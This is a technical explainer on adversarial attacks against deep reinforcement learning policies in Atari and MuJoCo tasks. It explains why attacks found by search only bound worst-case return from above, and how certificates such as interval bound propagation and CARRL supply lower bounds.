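# What adversarial training shows, and does not show, about the robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies

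## Background: policies, attacks and adversarial training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such networks play video games and steer simulated robots very well, but a change to their input too small for a person to notice can make them fail. Adversarial training is the most direct remedy. An optimiser searches for changes that harm the agent's performance, and the agent continues learning while those changes are applied. An agent trained this way usually copes better with the attacks it met in training, but it is harder to determine how well it copes with attacks that nobody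 has tried.

### States, policies and return

In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, for example, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left one. The Farama Foundation's documentation for *Pong* lists six possible actions and describes the observation as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. The game goes to 21, so the total lies between −21 and +21.

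Researchers write a task like this as a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single Pong picture does not meet this condition, because it shows the ball's position but not its direction. Researchers usually solve this by stacking several pictures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their networks the last four, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

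The policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability π(a | s) for each action. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the nominal return is its expected value when nobody interferes:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Learning algorithms differ in what the network computes. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing well from then on, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. Algorithms such as TRPO, A3C and PPO train a network to output the action probabilities directly. DDPG, which is designed for continuous actions such as torques, trains two networks, an "actor" that picks the action and a "critic" that estimates Q. An attacker can also use the critic.

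Most of the experiments use two families of test tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) provided an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, including Pong. DQN was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of those games, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), and its success made Atari a standard test.

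The other family runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and consists mostly of simple robots that must learn to move. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes Walker2d as a flat two-legged robot with seven rigid links and six powered joints, whose state is a list of 17 joint angles and velocities. The Gym Library documentation defines its reward at each step as a bonus for staying upright plus a reward for forward motion, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends if the walker falls or, by default, after 1,000 steps (Farama Foundation's current page). Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are similar. The two families pose different problems for an attacker. A stacked Pong observation holds 28,224 numbers, almost all of them redundant, while Hopper's holds 11, each of which describes a physical quantity.

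### What an attacker can change

This report covers attacks made after training, when the network's weights no longer change. It does not cover poisoning, which is tampering with the training itself. An attacker may be able to influence any of three things after training.

The attacker alters the *observations*, such as the picture or the sensor readings, before they reach the policy. The ball's actual position is unchanged, but the policy receives slightly wrong information about it.

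An attacker can change the physics of the environment by pushing the robot or altering its mass or the friction of the floor. In the Walker2d experiments of Pinto and colleagues, a second network applied forces to both of the walker's feet. The policy still receives correct observations of the state, but the attack makes that state harder to handle.

In a two-player game, the attacker may be the other player, bound by the same rules as the victim. The Farama Foundation documents a two-player version of Pong in which the player who scores a point receives +1 and the opponent receives −1. An attacker in this game can influence what the victim observes only by moving its own paddle.

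Attackers also differ in what they know about the policy. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients through the network. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can train another policy on the same task and compute perturbations against that one. Huang and colleagues found that these perturbations often worked on the target policy too, though less effectively, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

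For attacks on observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied the formal model that later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one ingredient to the ordinary process: a set B(s), for each state s, of the observations that the attacker may show there. This is the perturbation limit. In most experiments it contains everything within a distance ε of the truth, with no single number changed by more than ε:

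B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

For Atari, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. For Hopper, they set it to 0.075, with the different joint readings normalized to a common scale.

An attacker is then a function ν that picks some ŝ = ν(s) from B(s). The policy acts on ŝ, but the next state and the reward follow from the true s. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the point with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position: the error does not move the car, and the car hits a real wall. Write π∘ν for the policy under attack. The worst-case return of a fixed policy is what remains under the most harmful attacker the limit allows:

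J_wc(π) = min J(π∘ν), over all ν with ν(s) in B(s) for every s

The same quantity can be worked out state by state. If V(s) is the worst-case return from state s onwards, then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The false observation ŝ appears only inside π; everything else uses the true state. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the correct solution. A computer can do this exactly for a handful of states but not for Pong images, so search-based attacks are needed.

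Some standard results about decision processes fail when there is an attacker. Without one, a decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can always show it a state that leads it to the wrong action. A policy that acts at random, regardless of the state it is shown, still gets some reward. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under attack there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

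A policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal policy for a small grid with a target and some traps, and represented it as a lookup table. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by a single cell repeatedly steered the agent into a trap. A policy with a little memory of past observations almost cancelled the effect of that particular attacker.

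### Gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

To find a harmful ŝ, an attacker needs something to maximise. The usual choice is a loss L(θ, s, y), where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the action the policy prefers in the true state. The loss is large when the network gives that action a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for image classifiers, takes one step:

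ŝ = s + ε · sign( ∇ₛ L(θ, s, y) )

The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₛL indicates whether raising the corresponding input number would raise the loss. The attack then moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This requires only one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude method works. Suppose the output were a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. For the stacked Pong picture, with n = 28,224 and ε = 0.001, the shift is about 28m. Many real networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

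If the attacker has a limit on the total change to the image instead of a cap on each pixel, the most effective attack is to change a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example from Huang and colleagues, this added a fake ball below the real one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, with a smaller step size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ + α · sign( ∇ L(θ, ŝₖ, y) ) )

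Here Π moves the result back into B(s) whenever a step leaves it. For the limit above, this means clipping each number to its allowed range. FGSM is PGD with one full-sized step from the true state. PGD often starts at a random point in B(s), and a careful attacker runs it from many random points and keeps the result that is worst for the policy.

How close PGD gets to the true maximum has to be tested empirically. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that such a search might miss isolated points with much higher loss. Their evidence also came from image classifiers, whose answer to one input does not affect the next.

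Choosing a loss is a further difficulty in reinforcement learning, because pushing the policy away from its best action does not necessarily push it towards a bad one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value. For continuous actions, they followed the critic's gradient to look for an observation that would make the actor choose an action with a low Q-value. This attack depends on the critic's accuracy. Even with a perfect critic, it does not plan ahead, because a Q-value is the return expected if the agent acts sensibly afterwards, whereas the attacker intends to interfere again at later steps. All these losses are proxies for the attacker's goal of a low return over the whole episode.

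### The training loop

Adversarial training also started with classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM versions of them, made afresh as the weights changed. On handwritten digits, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues restated the idea as an optimisation with two layers, in which an inner search makes the loss as large as possible and an outer one adjusts the weights to bring it down. Carried over to policies, the problem is

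max over π of min over ν of J(π∘ν), with ν(s) in B(s) for every s

Nobody can compute the inner minimum, J_wc(π), for a policy of realistic size, so the training loop uses an attack it can find in place of the worst one. Pattanaik and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. Train a policy in the ordinary way, without interference.
2. Start a new episode. The environment supplies the true state s.
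3. Run the attack on the current network to get a false observation ŝ near s.
4. Let the policy choose its action from ŝ.
5. Carry out that action in the true state s, which yields a reward and the next true state.
6. Update the weights with the usual learning algorithm.
7. Go back to step 3 until the episode ends, then to step 2, for as many rounds as the budget allows.

Because step 3 uses the current weights, the attack changes as the policy does. Once training has repaired a weakness, targeting it no longer helps the attack, and the search moves on to another weakness if it can find one.

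Some researchers attack the policy at every step, while others attack at only half the steps so that it still performs well without an attack. The attack itself can also be learned. Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that, for an attacker facing a fixed policy, the policy and environment together form an ordinary decision process. The attacker's action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train an attacker, which can plan ahead and does not need the policy's gradients. Zhang and colleagues' training method alternates between updating the policy against a frozen attacker and updating the attacker against a frozen policy.

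### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues began this line of research in February 2017 by attacking trained policies on four Atari games with FGSM. In many cases, ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the return by half or more. A change that small disappears when the picture is rounded to 8-bit brightness values, so the attacker needs access to the numbers entering the network, not just the screen. They proposed adversarial training as future work.

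A few months later, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tried adversarial training on Pong. An agent retrained under FGSM became resistant to FGSM, including perturbations larger than those it had trained on. Kos and Song warned that the agent might still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as slower ones based on optimisation. When they mapped the policy's choices around a single frame, the regions belonging to different actions seemed, if anything, more fragmented after retraining than before.

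Work on robots aimed instead to make policies learned in simulation work despite differences between the simulator and the real world. Pinto and colleagues modelled these differences as extra forces and trained a second network, the adversary, to apply them. The policy and the adversary played a zero-sum game and were trained in turn, each while the other was held fixed. The researchers argued that the adversary had to keep learning because the policy could overfit to a fixed one. The adversary's force also had to be limited, because an adversary with unlimited force can always knock a walking robot over, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. The resulting policies performed better than those trained without an adversary when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

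Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, used gradients instead of a second learner to perturb the robot's state or physical parameters, and did so more often as training went on. They chose a loss that provoked large actions, on the rule of thumb that these tend to destabilise a robot. On the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, the adversarially trained agent did best under adversarial perturbations at the frequencies it had trained on, but an agent trained on random noise did better when the perturbations came more often than that. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one task and they picked the best of 15 training runs for each kind of agent.

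Pattanaik and colleagues (short conference version, 2018) ran the loop above on four tasks and gave the ordinary and hardened policies equal amounts of training. The hardened policies did better over a wide range of cart masses, pole lengths and engine powers. These tests changed the physics, whereas the training had used false observations. Whether the hardened policies resisted attacks on their observations remained largely unexamined until Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020, with discouraging results.

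Regularised training, the main alternative, adds a term to the training loss that penalises how much the policy's output can change within B(s). It runs no attacked episodes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes it as generally more efficient because it does not require collecting additional episodes.

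### Attacks from outside the training

An out-of-sample attack is one that the training procedure did not generate. It can stay within the perturbation limit used in training. If a Pong policy was trained against FGSM with ε = 1/255, fifty steps of PGD with the same ε would be an out-of-sample attack. So would a learned attacker, under the same limit, that causes a harmless-looking error now so that the policy loses the point a second later. The training problem covers both attacks, because the minimum is taken over everything in B(s). If either does serious damage, training did not solve the problem, most likely because its inner search was too weak.

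An out-of-sample attack can also break the limit. The attacker might double ε, shift the whole picture sideways by a few pixels, make the floor slippery, or play as an opponent with an unfamiliar style. Even a perfect solution to the training problem guarantees nothing against these attacks, because the problem never included them. A policy may still withstand them, as the robot experiments suggest, but each case needs its own test.

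## What a found attack proves about the worst case

Suppose an adversarially trained Pong policy averages 20 points without interference and 15 under a new attack that obeys the perturbation limit used in training. Its worst-case return under that limit is then at most 15. It could be 14 or −21, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

The derivation is short. J_wc(π) is the minimum of J(π∘ν) over every attacker ν that obeys the limit. The found attack, ν̂, is one of those attackers, and a minimum cannot be larger than any of the values it ranges over:

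J_wc(π) ≤ J(π∘ν̂)

Subtracting both sides from the nominal return reverses the inequality:

J(π) − J_wc(π) ≥ J(π) − J(π∘ν̂)

A found attack therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case return and a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, which is 5 points in this example. Trying more attacks and keeping the lowest return can only tighten these bounds. Failed attacks, however many, give no lower bound on the worst-case return except the trivial one that a Pong score cannot fall below −21.

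Sampling error affects the bound a little. Researchers estimate the expectation J(π∘ν̂) by averaging over a limited number of episodes, often 50. If they run hundreds of attacks and report the lowest average, it is low partly by chance. Rerunning that attack on fresh episodes removes the bias.

In a two-player game, the opponent takes the attacker's place. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Equilibrium play guarantees an average result of at least v* against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far its result against the best possible opponent falls below v*, averaged over the two seats. Any trained opponent gives a lower bound on this amount. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) recommends attack testing as a way of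 "constructively lower bounding the policies' exploitability".

An attack that does serious damage proves that the worst case is at least that bad. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports tests of poker programs with "local best response", a fast search for an opponent that exploits them. All the existing programs tested, including the second and third best in that year's computer poker competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. A better search could only have raised these estimates of exploitability.

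A test result that makes a policy look robust is much less reliable, as Timbers and colleagues showed with some very simple poker players whose worst-case losses they could calculate exactly. They trained an opponent against each player, using a neural network and a search with access to the player's policy. A player who always calls loses 2.33 big blinds to a perfect opponent, summed over the two seats (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The trained opponent won only 1.61, or 69% of that, even though this player ignores its cards. Local best response won 2.31, because its built-in rule of thumb suits an opponent who always calls. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent won 8.71 of a possible 8.80, and local best response won only 5.69. For a large network, nobody knows the exact worst-case loss, so nobody can tell how close an attack has come to it.

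The return measured under an attack is an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return, because another attack might lower it further. People sometimes call the result "a lower bound on robustness", which is right only in the sense that the policy resists at least the attacks that somebody tried. Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the optimal attacker as giving an "absolute lower bound" on the agent's reward, which is correct because they mean the exact minimum. In their experiments, a neural network approximates that attacker, and the return it produces is an upper bound on the minimum. They put "optimal" in quotation marks there for this reason.

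### The best attack as a decision problem

The distance between a found attack and the true minimum depends on the search. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved the lemma that justifies training an attacker by reinforcement learning: for a fixed policy without memory, the most harmful attacker is the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process. The states are those of the original task, and when the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the next state follows from

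p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's expected reward is the agent's with the sign reversed:

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

The penalty for showing an observation outside B(s) is so large that an optimal attacker never does it. The value of any permitted attacker is then the negative of the policy's return under that attacker, so maximising the attacker's value minimises the agent's return. The standard theory of decision processes then implies that there is a most harmful attacker that needs neither randomness nor memory, and that a computer can calculate it exactly on a small task. If the policy has memory, the attacker's state must also include what the policy remembers, because the same false observation can lead to different actions at different times.

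Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had arrived at the same decision process. They pointed out that the earlier gradient attacks evaluate each perturbation using the unattacked policy and never optimise over a whole episode. In MountainCar, one of their tests, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses one point per step. The policy averaged −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under a gradient attack and −173.6 under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with the same ε. The gradient attack gave a valid upper bound on the worst-case return, but it was at least 39 points too high.

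The lemma guarantees that a best attacker exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it. The attacker's problem can be harder than the agent's. A Pong agent chooses among six actions, while its attacker chooses 28,224 numbers at every step. Russo and Proutiere made this manageable by letting the attacker move only the ball or one of the paddles, by a single pixel. Their trained attacker still reduced the policy's score from the highest to nearly the lowest. Such a restriction leaves some permitted attackers out of the search, so the result is still a valid upper bound but may be looser.

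The lemma does not require a neural network. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2021 to compute the attacker that kept steering a lookup-table policy into a trap on their small grid. Reaching the target gave a reward of +1 and ended the game, while each visit to a trap gave −1 and the game went on, so the attack turned a return of +1 into an undiscounted total that fell without limit. With the example's discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return cannot fall below −10. FGSM and PGD could not have attacked this policy, because a lookup table has no gradient.

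Zhang and colleagues concluded that policies have two separate sources of weakness. The network may process a slightly altered observation incorrectly, and the policy may depend too heavily on exact observations even if the network processes them perfectly. Making the network less sensitive to small changes addresses the first weakness but may leave the second.

### Why an agent may need memory

If the attacker is fixed and the agent learns instead, the agent faces a partially observable decision process. It does not observe the true state s, only a signal ŝ, which appears with probability ν(ŝ | s). Two states that require different actions may produce the same signal. A policy without memory has to treat them alike, while a policy that remembers earlier observations and actions can often tell them apart.

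In the three-state example from the 2020 paper, the discount factor is 0.99 and the attacker may show the policy any state in place of any other. The policy that is best without an attacker takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100, but earns nothing under attack. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss earns 50 with or without the attack. A policy that always takes action 1 earns 100 starting from state 2 or 3 but nothing starting from state 1.

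If the agent has a memory and is told that it starts in state 1, it can take action 2 once and action 1 at every later step, collecting the full 100 while ignoring its observations. A policy without memory cannot do this, because it cannot distinguish the first step from the later ones.

In the grid world, the policy with memory almost cancelled the attack's effect with only eight internal states. But a solver had computed that policy against one fixed attacker. Another attacker, optimised against the new policy, might do more harm, so the near-perfect return is again only an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return.

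### A two-step example

An attack that does not plan ahead can fail badly even in a two-step task. The agent starts in state A, and the perturbation limit lets the attacker show it A, A′ or A″. Showing A″ makes the agent take an action that gives a high immediate reward but leads to state D, where the agent is vulnerable. Rewards are not discounted.

| Observation shown in A | First reward | Second reward | Total |
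|---|---|---|---|
| A (the truth) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A′ | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| A″ | 12 | 6 in state D, or −30 if attacked there | 18, or −18 |

An attacker that minimises the immediate reward shows A′, because 2 is less than 10 or 12. The measured return is 12. Adversarial training then fixes this weakness by making the policy act on A′ as it does on A. The attacker's options now give immediate rewards of 10, 10 and 12, so it shows A or A′. The measured return is 20, the same as the nominal return, and the measured damage has fallen from 8 to zero.

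Working backwards gives the true worst case. In D the most harmful attack leaves the agent with −30, so showing A″ leads to a total of 12 − 30 = −18. This is the lowest total available both before and after training. Both 12 and 20 were valid upper bounds on it, and training only made the bound looser. Repairing A″ instead of A′ would have raised the worst-case return from −18 to 12.

Suppose a slightly better attacker ranks the agent's actions by Q-value, which ignores later attacks. Before training, the three Q-values are 20, 12 and 18, so it also chooses A′ and measures 12. After the repair they are 20, 20 and 18, so it chooses A″, reaches D, attacks there and measures −18. The training seems to have made the agent much worse under this attacker, but completely successful under the one that uses immediate reward, even though the worst case did not change.

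### What training against an imperfect attacker optimises

The same thing can happen whenever an imperfect search supplies the attacks for training. Write ν̂(π) for the attack that the search finds against policy π. The training loop tries to raise the return under that attack, which has two parts:

J(π∘ν̂(π)) = J_wc(π) + gap(π), with gap(π) ≥ 0

Training can increase the measured return by improving the policy's worst case or by making that worst case harder for this particular search to find, and the objective rewards both equally. In the two-step example, the gap grew from 30 to 38 while J_wc did not change. The objective therefore overestimates the worst-case return of every policy, and choosing the policy with the best measured return favours policies with a large gap.

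Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, studied this gap in image classifiers and called it "obscurity". In ordinary testing, the average loss on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate that may err in either direction, but the loss against one chosen attacker can only understate the true risk. One competition-winning defence cleaned each picture with a second network before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy on attacked pictures when the attack had been computed for the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through both networks together, accuracy fell to zero. Another defence's accuracy fell from 75% to 10% under an attack that needs no gradients and instead estimates its search direction from trial changes to the picture.

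Those two defences added extra processing to a classifier, but Mądry and colleagues observed the effect in adversarial training itself. Networks they trained against FGSM with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM generates and had no resistance to PGD. The problem was milder with a small ε, because a single gradient step then often lands close to what PGD finds.

### Random attacks and the 3/n rule

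A tester can also draw attacks at random instead of searching for them, and this does support a statistical guarantee of a limited kind. Suppose that n attacks come independently from one fixed distribution, and that each has the same unknown probability p of succeeding. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p after a test without a single success:

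(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 harmless attacks, the limit is about 1%. This limit applies to the next attack drawn from the same distribution, but an attacker who optimises against the policy does not draw from that distribution.

The difference can be enormous when observations have many dimensions. In a weighted sum of Pong's 28,224 input numbers, with weights of equal size m, a gradient step of size ε shifts the result by 28,224εm. Moving each number up or down by ε at random typically shifts it by only √28,224 · εm, or 168εm. The chance that a random change produces even a tenth of the gradient step's shift is less than 10⁻⁶⁰, so no feasible number of random trials would be enough to match the gradient step.

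Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a similar difference without altering any observations. Their policies had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting posture. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers used records of falls by earlier versions of the policy that fell more often to train a network that predicts which postures are dangerous. They drew many postures at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took a median of 33 episodes.

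A tester who runs 10,000 random episodes on the median policy has about a 91% chance of seeing no fall, and could then correctly say that the fall rate is probably below 0.03%. That result would be of little use against somebody who chooses the starting posture, even though every posture the search used could have come up in the random test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, the tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the 300,000 the policy was trained on.

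Surviving a handful of published attack methods supports no statistical claim of this kind, because those methods are not a random sample of all possible attack methods. Even if they were, six failures in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that at most 39% of possible methods would succeed against the policy.

### The argument that a strong gradient attack is enough

From what has been shown so far, the gap between found and worst attacks could be large, but Mądry and colleagues made a serious case that it is small for a careful search. Their PGD restarts reached similar losses at different maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points do. If gradient searches end up at about the same loss wherever they start, a network that withstands PGD should withstand any other attack that relies on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where security also holds only against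 attackers with limited computing power.

Their results fit the argument. A network for handwritten digits, trained against PGD, classified 93.2% of images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, accuracy fell only to 89.3%, and none of the other attacks they tried did more damage. Uesato and colleagues' study of weak attacks provided independent support. The gradient-free search that had broken other defences did not break an adversarially trained network, and it found errors that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. They called this evidence "far from conclusive", but it is what we would expect if PGD were close to the best possible attack on such networks.

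For image classifiers, then, a strong gradient attack may come close to measuring the worst case. The argument does not carry over to policies, mainly because PGD maximises a loss that describes one decision, whereas the attacker wants a low return over the episode. In the two-step example, the attacker has only three observations to choose from and can check them all, so it maximises the loss exactly. The resulting return is still 12, when the worst case is −18. More steps and more starting points would not help, because the search has the wrong objective.

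Replacing the loss with a critic's Q-values accounts for some of the attack's future effects, but a suitable critic is not always available. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that policies trained with PPO often come with a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions, so it does not provide the Q-values this attack needs.

The attacks found so far also limit the training data, because an attack at one step changes which states come next. Training episodes contain only the states that the policy reaches under those attacks. In the two-step example, an attacker that minimises immediate reward never leads the agent to D, so the agent never trains there.

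Even for classifiers, the theory behind the training method is incomplete. Mądry and colleagues justified the method with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the network against all permitted perturbations. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum, but they acknowledged that their networks are not smooth and that PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied on experiments to show that training worked anyway. For the reasons above, the approximation is worse for policies.

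### The argument from exact best responses

Game theory has a stronger result for attackers that make no search errors. It concerns a finite zero-sum game between policies and attackers, and a procedure that keeps a list of each. Each round starts by solving the smaller game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists, which gives each side an optimal random mixture of its strategies. The procedure then computes the exact best response to each mixture, from among all possible strategies, and adds it to the responding side's list. It stops when neither best response improves on what its side already achieves.

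This procedure, known as double oracle, must stop because a finite game has only finitely many deterministic strategies. When it stops, no attacker can push the mixed policy below its value in the smaller game, so the upper bound from the found attacks equals the policy's worst-case return. Timbers and colleagues state that, in such games, the largest return one side can guarantee equals the smallest the other side can force. Training against attacks in this setting therefore produces a final policy with the best possible worst-case return.

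Deep reinforcement learning differs from this setting in several ways, and the most damaging is that exact best responses are no longer available. The stopping rule depends on that exactness. If the attacker is a trained network, "no improvement found" may only mean that its training failed, as it partly did against the poker player who always calls. Computing the exact response is infeasible for large games. Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for one form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷⁰.

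The usual training loop also keeps no lists. It has one current policy and one current attacker, and each adapts to the latest version of the other. Two players who do this in rock-paper-scissors go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria in games with continuous choices usually cycle or diverge. Gleave saw something similar with simulated robots. A policy retrained against the opponent that had beaten it learned to resist that opponent, but repeating the attack produced a new opponent that tripped it up.

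Finally, a mixed policy picks one of its members at random at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout, which requires memory. Most policies in the experiments have no memory beyond a few stacked frames, so the guarantee does not cover them. Training can therefore settle, with the attacker finding nothing new, for reasons unrelated to an equilibrium. The measured return does not show whether the policy has become robust or the attacker has stopped learning. A stronger attack may show that the attacker had stopped learning, but ruling this out requires a lower bound on the worst-case return.

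## What a certificate proves, and how far it reaches

A certificate supplies that lower bound. It is a proof that the policy's return stays at or above some value L under every attack within the perturbation limit, including attacks that plan ahead and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Together with the upper bound from a found attack, it encloses the worst case:

L ≤ J_wc(π) ≤ J(π∘ν̂)

The Pong policy scored 15 under the new attack. If someone proves that it can never average less than 9, its worst-case return lies between 9 and 15. A stronger attack might narrow this 6-point range by lowering the upper end, and a tighter proof might narrow it by raising the lower end.

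Proving a better bound on the return than the trivial −21 is difficult. Many certificates prove only that the policy's action in one particular state cannot change, and do not concern the return.

### Bounds through one small layer

Most of these proofs begin with a bound on the network's output. Interval bound propagation finds one by replacing every number in the network with a range. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a Q-value for each of two actions:

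z₁ = s₁ − s₂ and z₂ = s₁ − 2s₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

Q(s, 1) = 2h₁ − h₂ and Q(s, 2) = 0.4 + h₂

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the observation (1, 0.5), the Q-values are 1.0 and 0.4, so the policy takes action 1. If an attacker can move each input by up to ε = 0.1, s₁ can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and s₂ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

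A weighted sum is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and those with negative weights are at their highest. So z₁ runs from 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and z₂ from 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 to 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. The ReLU leaves the range of z₁ unchanged and narrows the range of z₂ to [0, 0.3]. By the same rule, Q(s, 1) lies between 0.3 and 1.4, and Q(s, 2) between 0.4 and 0.7.

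These ranges are correct, but they overlap, so they do not prove that action 1 stays ahead. With ε = 0.05, the ranges are 0.65 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.55. This proves that action 1 stays ahead, because the ranges do not overlap.

Action 1 also stays ahead at ε = 0.1, by at least 0.2 everywhere in the box. Interval arithmetic fails to prove this because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires s₂ = 0.6, with the highest value of h₂, which requires s₂ = 0.4. In a deep network, this looseness in the bounds can grow from layer to layer.

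Tighter methods keep track of the inputs. When z can take either sign, between l and u, the ReLU lies below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For h₂ the line is 0.5z₂ + 0.15. Putting this in place of h₂ gives

Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 2) = 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.4 ≥ 2z₁ − z₂ − 0.7 = s₁ − 0.7 ≥ 0.2

This happens to be the exact answer, but the bounds for larger networks are usually somewhat loose. Researchers call the approach convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, and that the tighter method they chose is a few times slower than an ordinary pass.

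### Choosing actions by their guaranteed value

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use such bounds while the agent is acting. Their method, CARRL, which they first presented in 2019, takes a DQN that somebody has already trained and changes only how it picks actions. The agent sees ŝ and assumes that the true state lies within ε of it. For each action it computes a lower bound Q_l(ŝ, a) on the Q-value over that whole box, and it takes the action with the highest one:

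a_CARRL = argmax over a of Q_l(ŝ, a)

In the small network, the straight-line bounds give 0.6 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, so CARRL takes action 1. Plain interval bounds would give 0.3 and 0.4, and the agent would take action 2, which is worse everywhere in the box. A loose bound can therefore make the agent behave worse and the proof weaker.

CARRL also limits how far its chosen action can fall short of the best one. In the true state, the gap between their Q-values is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the chosen action's lower bound, Q_l(ŝ, a_CARRL). In this example the limit is 1.25 − 0.6 = 0.65, although the actual gap is zero.

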